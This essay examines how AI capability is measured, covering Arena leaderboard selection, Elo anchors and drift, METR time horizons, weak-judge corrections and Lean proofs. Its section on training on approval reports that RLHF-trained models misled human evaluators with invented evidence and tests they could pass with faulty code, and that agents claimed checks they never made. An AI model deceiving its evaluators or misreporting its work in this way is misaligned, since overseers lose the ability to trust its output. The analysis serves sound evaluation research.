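Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from this noise. Arena put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. It rejected a much larger figure from a simulation in the paper because the researchers had themselves chosen the spread between variants. The paper also reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for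 10 variants in one place and 50 points for 20 in another. Arena's smaller estimate is more credible for the gain from luck alone.

Arena also argued that the gain disappears as new votes come in. It does, but how quickly depends on the number of new votes. If a model's rating is 13 points too high after 3,000 votes and the model then receives another 3,000, the average over all 6,000 is still about 6 points too high.

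But new votes remove only the luck. Suppose the 27 variants are equally capable but differ in tone, and their true appeal to voters varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 3,000 votes each, the winner would be expected to score about 24 points above the average variant. About 7 of those points would come from luck and would fade with new votes. The other 17 would come from a tone that voters prefer, so they would remain however many people voted, even though the winner is no more capable than the others.

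Arena thinks it is good that its votes help companies find their best models. Willison objected that an early reply from Arena skipped the most interesting point, that companies could test dozens of models and publish only the highest-scoring one.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. It first planned that if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, if Arena tested a model anonymously before release, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* also requires a company that wants a model listed before its official release to confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

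These rules deal with lucky scores and switched models. Companies may still test several variants and get the results privately from Arena. So a company can keep choosing the variant that voters like best, as long as it releases that one.

### Training on approval

A company can select only from variants it has already made, but training can produce new ones that voters like even more. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a sample of answers, and the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgments. It then trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

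Even ordinary training on Arena examples can greatly change this kind of result. Singh, Nan and colleagues trained versions of a model on data mixtures with 0% to 70% Arena data. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with an AI judge, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, equivalent to gaining about 200 rating points against a fixed opponent. The benefit on other tasks was limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses no human votes, so it can't show what would happen on the live site.

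In October 2026, Arena reported a more direct example. Training on 5 million of its votes, together with explicit scoring criteria, had moved an image generator called FLUX.2-dev to second place in its live ranking. Images are largely meant to please the viewer, so this may well be real progress. But when people judge whether an answer is correct, the answer that pleases them may not be the right one.

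Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the gap between human approval and correctness on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People judged answers to 250 questions from each task without knowing whether they came from the model before or after RLHF. The 35 people who judged the reading answers had the story and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program and the option of running the code.

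The reward came from a different source in each of three setups:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, a model trained on ratings for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, a model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

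Approval rose in all three setups, but the models' accuracy barely changed. In the first row, people were wrong more often after training than they would have been by tossing a coin. The last column shows the false-positive rate, which Wen and colleagues calculated only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The rise of 24.1 percentage points in the first row is therefore not due to a change in which questions the model got wrong.

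The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. Some of their arguments used selected or invented evidence about the story, and others had subtle gaps in their logic. In programming, the evaluators wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average, and the trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed them. Its code was also harder to read. One detection method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to hide faults, but it did no better than chance here.

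### A dispute about the experiment

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind this result and argued that the model learned to give convincing answers because its training rarely gave it enough information to find correct ones. The code cut each story to 482 tokens, from an average of about 5,000, so the passage the model needed was usually missing. GPT-4o judged that between 86% and 89% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it. In programming, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

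They then repeated the training for the second row of the table with these problems corrected. Both models got the full story, the chatbot had to reason before it answered, and a newer model, Llama 3.1, replaced Llama 2. Accuracy rose from about 50% in the original to above 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. This suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the full story.

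The original researchers replied that they had made the reward flawed on purpose. The reward model was meant to imitate people with little time, who can't check a long text either. The researchers had neither told the model being trained to deceive anyone nor rewarded it for doing so, and they consider shortened inputs common in practice. They maintained that the deception was unintended, but accepted that the line between intended and unintended deception is open to debate.

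The critique makes the original figures a poor guide to how often ordinary training has this effect. A model that can find the right answer, and is rewarded for doing so, can win approval more easily that way than by bluffing. But the critics corrected only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human study. Their run shows that the model was right more often, but not whether people would have been better or worse at spotting its remaining errors.

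The original human study still shows that people can become much worse at recognizing a model's mistakes after the model is trained against a flawed reward. One flaw was that the reward model couldn't check the answer, and any judge has the same problem when the work is too difficult to verify. The other flaw is less relevant to very strong candidates, because a candidate that can do the task doesn't need to guess.

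There is little direct evidence from 2026 on whether training on approval makes the newest models' errors harder to see. In October, Arena compared 27 models across 90,000 real agent sessions and found that even leading models sometimes claimed to have made checks they hadn't made. A user who reads only the model's report would count such a session as a success. But newer generations did better overall, and the comparison doesn't show what kind of training led to the false claims.

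Training can also raise a rating by making a model better. In November, Arena reported a gain of 50 Arena points from training in which AI agents used the finished applications and supplied the reward. That reward depends more on whether an application works than on how it looks at first sight, so a jump in votes after training isn't evidence that a model has learned to win votes without improving.

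### Mistakes the judge can't see

Training a model on judges' verdicts threatens constancy, the assumption that a judge's error rates are the same for every candidate. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators rejected 59% of the model's wrong answers to reading questions before this training and only 35% of its wrong answers to the same questions afterwards. The evaluators worked under the same conditions throughout, so the difference came from the answers.

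Suppose a judge accepts every right answer and catches 80% of obvious errors but only 10% of hidden ones. A candidate starts with obvious errors in 20% of its answers and hidden errors in another 20%. Its developer then trains it until obvious errors remain in only 2% of its answers. The training may have corrected the other obvious errors, or it may have turned them into hidden ones:

| Candidate | Obvious errors | Hidden errors | True accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Errors the judge catches |
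|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% | 60% | 82.0% | 45% |
| Errors corrected | 2% | 20% | 78% | 96.4% | 16% |
| Errors hidden | 2% | 38% | 60% | 94.6% | 14% |

The judge sees almost the same improvement in both cases, but only one trained candidate is more accurate. As with the long and short agent runs, the judge treats every candidate alike, but constancy still fails because the candidates now make different mixtures of errors.

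This is enough to put a worse candidate first. If an untrained rival is right 75% of the time and its errors are half obvious and half hidden, the judge accepts about 89% of its answers, compared with 94.6% for the candidate that learned to hide its errors. If these marks decide paired comparisons, with a coin toss for ties, the candidate that hides its errors wins about 53% of them despite being less accurate.

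Trusted labels collected before the training, when the judge caught 45% of errors, wouldn't fix this. With those labels, the standard correction would estimate that the candidate that hid its errors is 88% accurate, when it is still only 60% accurate.

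## Fixing the scale: anchors, drift and human reference points

A rating can mislead even when every result behind it is correct. Results between candidates show only the differences between their ratings, so a tester has to choose a zero and assume that a one-point difference means the same at both ends of the scale. For programs far above every human, the zero may depend on games that people played decades ago, and no human is strong enough to check that assumption at the top.

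### What an anchor does

The number 400 in the Elo formula sets the unit of the scale, and an anchor, a player whose rating is held constant, sets its zero point. Suppose a tester holds one program's rating at 2,000. If the program improves by 50 points, everyone else's rating falls by about 50 points, although they play as well as before. An anchor therefore has to keep playing at the same strength. A chess program saved on a disk doesn't change, so it makes a better anchor than a person, who learns and ages. An AI model that runs only on its developer's servers is a riskier anchor, because the developer can update or withdraw it.

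When a tester retires an anchor, its old results still connect it to the candidates it played. Newcomers can join the scale only by playing those candidates, so each generation adds a link between the newest candidates and the anchor. A link is also added when an anchor starts losing every game, because the tester then needs opponents of intermediate strength. Pohl avoids these extra links by using the newest Stockfish as the anchor, which keeps comparisons among the best programs precise but gives up the connection to human ratings.

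On a scale with two fixed points, like the Epoch index, an error in the measured gap between them stretches or shrinks every other distance in proportion.

### How error builds up along a chain

If a candidate scores a share p of n games without draws, the standard error of the rating gap is about

174 / √(n p (1 − p))

One hundred games at a 75% score therefore measure a gap of 191 points with a standard error of about 40 points. The squares of independent errors add, so a ladder of ten such links has a standard error of 40 × √10, or about 127 points. The 95% margin is then about 250 points either way, before any systematic error. Draws make the games less noisy. If the stronger side won half the games and drew the other half, the standard error would be 23 points for a link and 73 for the ladder.

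Testers can choose how far apart to place the rungs. The table divides 1,000 games without draws equally among the links of a ladder that spans about 1,900 points.

| Links | Gap per link | Stronger side's score | Games per link | Standard error of the whole ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95 points | 63% | 50 | 228 points |
| 10 | 191 points | 75% | 100 | 127 points |
| 5 | 382 points | 90% | 200 | 92 points |
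| 2 | 954 points | 99.6% | 500 | 172 points, if the weaker side scores at all |

For a fixed number of games, links of roughly 400 points work best in theory. But they depend more than shorter links do on the formula being accurate for lopsided games, where official chess ratings have been inaccurate.

The accumulated error affects the distance between the ends of the ladder but hardly changes the order of two neighbors, which depends on their own games. A list can therefore reliably show which of two top programs is stronger even if its estimate of their lead over a human champion is off by hundreds of points.

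### Closed pools

Grinberg's *Killer Bloodgood* reports that Claude Bloodgood reached a rating of 2043 in the early 1960s, while he was rating statistician for the Virginia Chess Federation. He later spent decades in prison, where he organized tournaments and matches against other inmates. The Chessgames page *Claude Frizzel Bloodgood* says that by 1996 his rating was 2702, the second highest in the United States, but that his real strength was almost certainly much lower.

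A player who beats only weak opponents reaches such a rating slowly. With K at 16, a player who starts at 2043 and wins every game needs about 10,800 wins to reach 2702 against opponents rated 1500, but only about 1,100 against opponents rated 1900. A closed pool can supply weak opponents with inflated ratings, because a newcomer's first rating usually depends on the ratings of the people they play. If those are too high, the newcomer also starts too high, then loses points to the player who beats everyone. The inmates seldom played outsiders, which would have exposed the error.

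A program that trains by playing its own earlier versions is also in a closed pool. KataGo's developers rate its networks from more than a million games the networks have played against each other, and warn that the ratings may be "mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets." Each new network learns to exploit its predecessors' habits, so it may gain more against them than against other opponents.

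The zero of a training scale can also be very far from any human's level. In the forum thread *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?*, a Go player asks how a rating of 12,000 compares with a top professional's. According to one answer, Leela Zero's scale puts random play at zero, while AlphaGo's starts from a known human level, so the two can't be compared. Taken literally, a rating of 12,000 means odds of 10³⁰ to 1 against a player who moves at random. No one could test that prediction, and the odds against a professional can't be worked out from it.

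### Drift in official chess ratings

Official chess ratings have drifted even though the pool is open. When one player gains as many points as the other loses, a game only transfers points between them. A child who enters at 1000 and improves to 1600 eventually takes 600 points from other players, none of whom got worse. For example, suppose a player rated 1600 meets a junior who is rated 1400 but already plays at 1600 strength. The higher-rated player scores 50% instead of the expected 76%, and with K at 16 loses about 4 points per game on average.

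In an analysis for the International Chess Federation (FIDE), Sonas called this "rating deflation" and blamed it on a formula that set players' first ratings too low. He also found that ratings had spread out too far over the previous decade, so favorites kept scoring less than their ratings predicted. The problem therefore affects the size of a rating point as well as the scale's zero. According to Lichess' *Ratings Are Broken*, lower-rated players were already winning more often than predicted in 2012, and the trend has grown since.

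FIDE had softened the effect by counting any gap above 400 points as 400. Suppose a player rated 2400 scores 93% against players rated 1800. Without this rule, the expected score is 97%, so the player loses about 0.6 points per game, with K at 16. With the rule, the expected score is 91% and the player gains about 0.3. In January 2022 FIDE limited the rule to one game per tournament. Smerdon (2023), in *Repairing the FIDE Standard Elo rating system*, estimated that about 24,000 players lost points as a result and asked FIDE to return the points.

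FIDE chose a broader correction. ChessBase's *FIDE seeks public discussion about proposed rating changes* describes a proposal to give extra points to everyone rated below 2000, or 85% of rated players. The bonus would range from 400 points for players at 1000 to none at 2000. If it falls in a straight line, a player at 1500 moves to 1700, and every gap below 2000 immediately shrinks by 40%. *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (Sonas, 2024) reports that the FIDE Council approved a final version in December 2023 and that it took effect the following March.

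Otto Milvang objected that a one-time adjustment does nothing to stop ratings from sinking again. *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300,000 players* also reports his argument that no one can tell whether the large rating difference between players in India and Germany is real, and that compression won't help. According to a blog post on the chess site Lichess, such differences spread because new players start at their country's rating level and pass the error on when they play abroad.

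Milvang seems to have been right that the problem would continue. *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, which uses data from March 2024 to June 2025, finds that ratings fell at every percentile, including the top 1%. But percentiles also fall when many weaker players join, so this doesn't prove that a player of constant strength lost points. To measure that, FIDE would need an anchor that doesn't change, such as a fixed program that plays in human tournaments every year.

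### Putting chess programs on the human scale

Chess programs once played in human tournaments, and those results linked computer ratings to human ones. The Swedish computer chess association, SSDF, tied its rating list to human ratings through a few hundred games against Swedish tournament players around 1990. In 2000 it lowered the whole list by 100 points because results against people suggested that the ratings were too high.

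Sonas reported that by 2003 the list was based on 90,000 games between programs. These games measured the gaps between programs very precisely but added no information about how the programs compared with humans. If that comparison rests on 300 games between evenly matched sides, its standard error is about 20 points, and the same error applies to every program on the list. Sonas counted each game with a human as twice as significant as a game with another program when judging a program's strength against people.

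The program Brutus had no recorded games against rated humans before a tournament in Lippstadt in 2003. Sonas had estimated its rating at between 2630 and 2690 from its games against other programs. In Lippstadt it scored 9 out of 11, a performance rating of about 2765. Eleven games leave an uncertainty of around 100 points, so the difference may have been luck, but it illustrates how little a program's games against other programs could establish about its results against humans.

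Sonas also found that programs did worse than expected against weaker humans and better than expected against the strongest. This may mean only that programs play differently from people, or the human scale may already have been too spread out. If the real gaps in strength were only 80% as large as the ratings show, a program should score about 80% rather than 85% against someone rated 300 points lower, and 20% rather than 15% against someone rated 300 points higher. Both patterns would then appear even if programs played like people. His later findings about human favorites make the second explanation plausible, although most of that evidence comes from after 2012.

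The explanation matters for calibration because, on such a stretched scale, testers who rate a program only against much weaker humans will underrate it, and the error grows with the gap in strength. As programs improved, they became much stronger than all their human opponents.

### Handicap games

A handicap can make the result uncertain again. In chess, the stronger side gives odds by starting without a pawn or a piece. In 2016 the program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura 2½–1½ in a four-game match with a different handicap in each game. More recently, versions of Leela Chess Zero trained for odds chess have beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight.

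Suppose one program starts without a knight and scores 50% against players rated 2300, while another does so against players rated 2500. The second is better at giving knight odds, even if both would win every ordinary game against the same people. To turn this into an ordinary rating, a tester needs to know how many rating points a knight is worth, and that depends on the players. An extra knight is a modest advantage between beginners, who constantly lose pieces, but it nearly always wins between grandmasters. Testing the program against a copy of itself with an extra knight would give no finite value for the knight, because the copy would win every game.

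Go has a better system, in which the weaker player places extra stones before the game. Amateur ranks roughly follow the number of stones needed to even the game, so a player three ranks weaker takes about three. This lets strong programs play informative games against people and expresses the gap in a unit that players understand.

However, handicap games test a skill that ordinary games don't. A program that only maximizes its chance of winning can play badly when it starts far behind, because its estimated chance is almost equally low after every move. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* says that KataGo also tries to improve the score, which helps it find strong moves from a bad start, while programs such as ELF struggle. Two programs that are equal in ordinary games could therefore earn very different handicap results. A human also beat KataGo after giving it nine stones, but did so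 by using the cyclic attack and was not nine stones stronger in general.

### Human time as an anchor

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the time people need for a task as a human reference point, rather than a human opponent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. Models then attempt the same tasks, typically six times each, and a program scores most of the results.

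For each model, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. With t as a task's human time, the curve is

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ t

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its ability equals the task's difficulty, so it is as likely to succeed as to fail. Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. It then succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. These lengths are the time a person would take, used as a measure of difficulty, and the model may finish much faster.

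A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length may still always succeed on some of them and always fail on others. GPT-5's horizon was a little over 2 hours. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. Automatic scoring removes the need for a judge, but the scale still depends on timing people who can finish the tasks. It therefore has no measured reference points beyond the limit of human ability, and they may run out sooner.

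### Running out of long tasks

In practice METR ran out much sooner. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, to 31. METR had actually timed people on only five of these and used estimates for the rest. The changes moved the horizons of models that were themselves unchanged:

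| Model | Horizon with the old tasks | Horizon with the new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It could re-estimate only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer public. It kept the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so its long-run trend combines results from two different tests.

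A month later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded set as nearly saturated. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it noted there that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

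Longer tasks are hard to make. In the discussion *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a METR researcher replied to critics that money isn't the only obstacle. METR had built a task set called MirrorCode with Epoch AI, but models had partly mastered it before it was finished. Another participant points out that most work lasting more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, and expects that many future measures won't use human hours at all. Cotra notes that the length of a weeks-long task depends on how many people do it, since they can divide the work, which is rarely possible with a one-hour task.

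On November 20, METR published an update with far longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes those capabilities as "getting harder to measure." *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for one task, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these test work that a program can't mark, so they need judges again. METR's staff can recognize a poor design today, but they may not be able to rank two designs that are both better than their own, and Arena's voters have the same problem.

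### How firm is the human anchor?

The human times contain errors too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) refitted the data while allowing for failed human attempts, small samples and guessed times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the times by the same number doesn't change their ratios. The doubling time would change if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

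The kind of work affects the measured horizon more than these errors do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on work inside the companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times longer. Extrapolation may explain some of the difference, since METR hadn't measured these models at those lengths. But METR also warns that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of work.

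Another option is to use human reliability as the reference and find the task length at which a model becomes no more reliable than a person. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this length is where two falling reliability lines cross. If the model's line is only slightly steeper, they cross at a very long task length. The post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports such a result, equal to more than 800,000 years. The two slopes had become almost the same, so a tiny change in either could move the crossing point by millennia or eliminate it. The result doesn't mean that Claude could do a project of that length.

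### What 100 points are worth

The rating formula defines a 100-point lead as a 64% expected score, at both 1,500 and 3,500. The two leads may still represent different amounts of skill. Comparing those amounts requires a measure other than the rating, and the result depends on which measure the tester chooses.

Go handicaps offer a human reference point. For many years the European Go Federation's formula gave a player one rank above another a 62% chance of winning near the bottom of its scale and 81% near the top. One rank is about one handicap stone at both ends, but it corresponds to roughly 90 Elo points among beginners and 250 among the best amateurs. Strong players waste less of an advantage, so the same advantage decides more of their games. A gap of 100 Elo points therefore represents fewer stones at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

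The time people take to complete a task can also anchor the scale, but difficulty need not rise in proportion to time. Understanding AI, a newsletter, noted that GPT-2 could complete tasks that take people about two seconds and GPT-5 tasks that take them about three hours. It concluded that GPT-5's were 5,400 times "harder," which is the ratio of the times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the relationship between difficulty and human time on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results and fitted a flexible curve relating it to human time.

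The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks are barely harder for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's straight line. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect tasks beyond the current limit of about 30 hours to follow the line either, so equal steps on a future chart could again represent very different amounts of improvement.

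Their fit also gives each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting ability to time. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. The trend in ability therefore holds despite the criticism, but its conversion into minutes and hours is less certain.

Computation is a third possible measure. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, lightvector, who wrote KataGo, says that in many games Elo grows roughly with the logarithm of the computation used for learning or for each move. If each doubling adds 100 points, a program needs 20 doublings, or about a million times the computation, to climb from 1,500 to 3,500. If the program uses one unit of computation at 1,500, it needs one more unit to reach 1,600, but about a million more to go from 3,500 to 3,600.

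## Ways to strengthen a weak judge

A tester with a weak judge can check some of the judge's verdicts against true labels, choose tasks whose results a computer can check without a judge, or help the judge. True labels remove the judge's bias, but when the candidate is more accurate than the judge, verdicts can replace at most half of the labels the tester would otherwise need. Critiques and debates have helped judges in experiments, most clearly when the judge lacked information rather than ability.

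### Correcting many verdicts with a few true labels

Suppose an AI judge marks 85% of a candidate's answers to 100,000 questions as correct. Experts check the candidate's answers to another 400 questions and find that 70% are correct, while the judge marks 83% of the same 400 as correct. The judge overestimated accuracy by 13 percentage points on this sample, so a better estimate of the candidate's accuracy on the 100,000 questions is 85 − 13 = 72%.

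Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. In general,

estimated accuracy = average verdict on the unmarked answers + average of (true mark − verdict) on the marked answers

The experts measure the judge's error separately for each candidate, so the error doesn't need to be the same for all of them. With enough true labels, the method still ranks the candidates correctly even if the judge is generous to one and harsh to another.

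The verdicts add precision only if they correlate with the truth across one candidate's answers. Call this correlation r. A refined version of the method gives the verdicts less weight when r is small, so that a useless judge does no harm. Dorner and colleagues show that this version multiplies the effective sample size by at most 1/(1 − r²), however many verdicts the tester collects. They also prove that no other unbiased method does better when answers are marked right or wrong.

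| Correlation between verdict and truth (r) | Largest gain in effective sample size | True labels that do the work of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 910 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 750 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 190 |

High correlations are rare for open-ended conversation. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with Arena's voters in 68% of comparisons. If a model wins about half of its comparisons, this corresponds to an r of about 0.37. A thousand human votes plus unlimited GPT-5.2 verdicts would then be worth about 1,155 human votes.

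### Why the gain stops at two

In their main theorem, Dorner and colleagues show that r² can't exceed one half if the judge's marks are correct at least half the time but no more often than the candidate's answers are. The gain therefore can't exceed 2.

Suppose a candidate answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones correctly. The judge flags 180 answers as wrong, but half of them are right. Here r² is 0.39, so 1,000 true labels are worth about 1,640. If the judge instead caught all 100 wrong answers and wrongly flagged 100 right ones, they would be worth 1,800. If the judge were even more accurate on both right and wrong answers, the gain would approach a factor of 2 without reaching it, because half of the flagged answers would still be false alarms.

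The limit is less strict when the judge is better than the candidate. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the candidate could multiply the value of the labels by up to 8.

The limit on the gain tightens when a weaker model's answers serve as the answer key and reverse the ranking. The gain then can't exceed 1.125. For the candidate that was right on 90 of 100 questions, with a judge that was right on 60, it is only 1.05. True labels restore the correct order, but the judge contributes almost nothing.

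High agreement with the truth doesn't mean a judge saves labels either. If a candidate is right 99% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer agrees with the truth 99% of the time but saves no labels.

In experiments, the gains were often smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, the best possible gain stayed below 2 except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, a far weaker model. When GPT-4 judged MT-Bench conversations, the gain came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence in place of a yes-or-no mark helped a little. The gain then slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged a model five percentage points less accurate than itself, but not when it judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

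The theorem assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing one. When judging is much easier, the judge can be more accurate than the candidate, and the savings can be larger.

### Spending the labels well

A ranking depends on differences between candidates, so the tester should have experts mark both candidates' answers to the same questions. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* on six sets of machine translations, treating people's scores as the truth. Giving the two systems different texts raised the variance of the corrected estimates by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the set.

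They also found that the share of human labels saved is roughly the squared correlation between how much better the automatic score rates one translation than another and how much better people rate it. With one AI metric used alone, 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

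A tester can get much of the benefit with an even simpler method. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten groups by an AI judge's score and collected human labels from each group in proportion to its size. Then correcting the result with the AI judge's scores reduced the squared error by only another 1% to 5%. They also warn that a method can estimate each system's score more precisely and still be worse at picking the best system.

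These two studies use human labels as the ground truth. When a candidate is better than the experts, the experts' labels may be wrong too. If they are, prediction-powered inference corrects the judge toward the experts' mistakes.

### Knowing only the limits of the judge's errors

Sometimes a tester can't measure the judge's error rates for every candidate but can be confident that they lie within certain limits. Suppose the judge accepts between 80% and 90% of right answers and rejects between 70% and 90% of wrong ones. Each candidate's true accuracy must then lie in a range:

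| Candidate | Answers the judge accepts | Possible true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 83% to 100% |
| B | 70% | 67% to 86% |
| C | 60% | 50% to 71% |

A is certainly more accurate than C, even if the judge treats them differently within those limits. B's range overlaps both of the others, so its rank is still uncertain. Collecting more verdicts won't resolve this, but tighter limits on how differently the judge treats them might.

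*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy from a few human labels and a judge's verdicts. It finds the accuracy and judge error rates that best explain both, while keeping the error rates within ranges calculated from the labeled answers. This lowered the estimate's squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. Also splitting the answers by the judge's confidence brought the reduction to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

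Wrong limits cause an error that more data doesn't remove. Limits from old labels are especially risky if a developer has since trained the candidate to hide its mistakes. The experiments paired small candidates with larger judges, such as a 0.5-billion-parameter candidate with an 8-billion-parameter judge, so they don't show how much the method helps when the candidate is stronger than the judge.

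### Proofs that a computer can check

Solving a problem can require a long search through ideas that fail, while checking a solution means following the one that worked. The P versus NP problem concerns how general this difference is. Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally describes P = NP as the idea that everything efficiently verifiable is also efficiently computable. Most researchers believe P = NP is false.

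The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, shows how large the difference can be. The conjecture was that polynomial functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes a counterexample in three dimensions that fits in one social media post. A reader can check it by calculating a determinant, which is −2 everywhere, and confirming that several inputs give the same output.

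Long proofs need a different kind of check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes out every definition and step, and a program tests each step against fixed rules of logic. This check doesn't require understanding why the argument works.

In November 2026 two AI companies used Lean for their proofs of VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. A computer can calculate the determinant quickly, but Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that no comparably fast method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

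Anthropic's Claude proved Valiant's conjecture in a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI released its own proof less than four hours later, with about 440,000 lines, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). Sophie Huiberts, who studies optimization, reported that Lean also verified OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture that week. That conjecture held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron.

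Lean doesn't check whether the theorem it has verified is the one in the paper. As 新智元 points out, a person still has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the paper's claim. But this is much less work than checking the whole argument, and someone who could never have found the proof can do it.

### From solved problems to a ranking

A solved problem sets a lower limit on ability. The November proofs show that these systems can solve problems no mathematician had solved in decades, but not which system is stronger. Both companies' systems proved VP ≠ VNP, so that problem doesn't separate them. Neither the four hours between the releases nor the length of the code measures ability. Successes also don't show how many other problems each system tried and failed to solve.

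To rank candidates, a tester needs many problems that only some of them solve, and needs to give each candidate the same budget and record every failure. Suppose candidate A can solve 20% of a set of open problems and candidate B can solve 10%, independently of each other. Then 18% of the problems would be solved by A alone and 8% by B alone. The tester would need about 200 problems to be reasonably sure of detecting A's lead. At $300 per attempt, the budget in the Erdős benchmark, testing both candidates would cost up to $120,000.

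The cost of the search varies greatly with the problem. The Next Web reports that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars, to obtain its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. But it spent only about $2,000 on the ten open problems described in *OpenAI Solved 10 Open Math Problems for $2,000* (Vidmar, 2026). Once a company publishes a Lean proof, anyone can check it, however much the search cost.

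Two mathematicians recognized their own uncited arguments in those ten proofs, according to Vidmar. A proof checker can confirm that an argument is correct, but not that the candidate thought of it.

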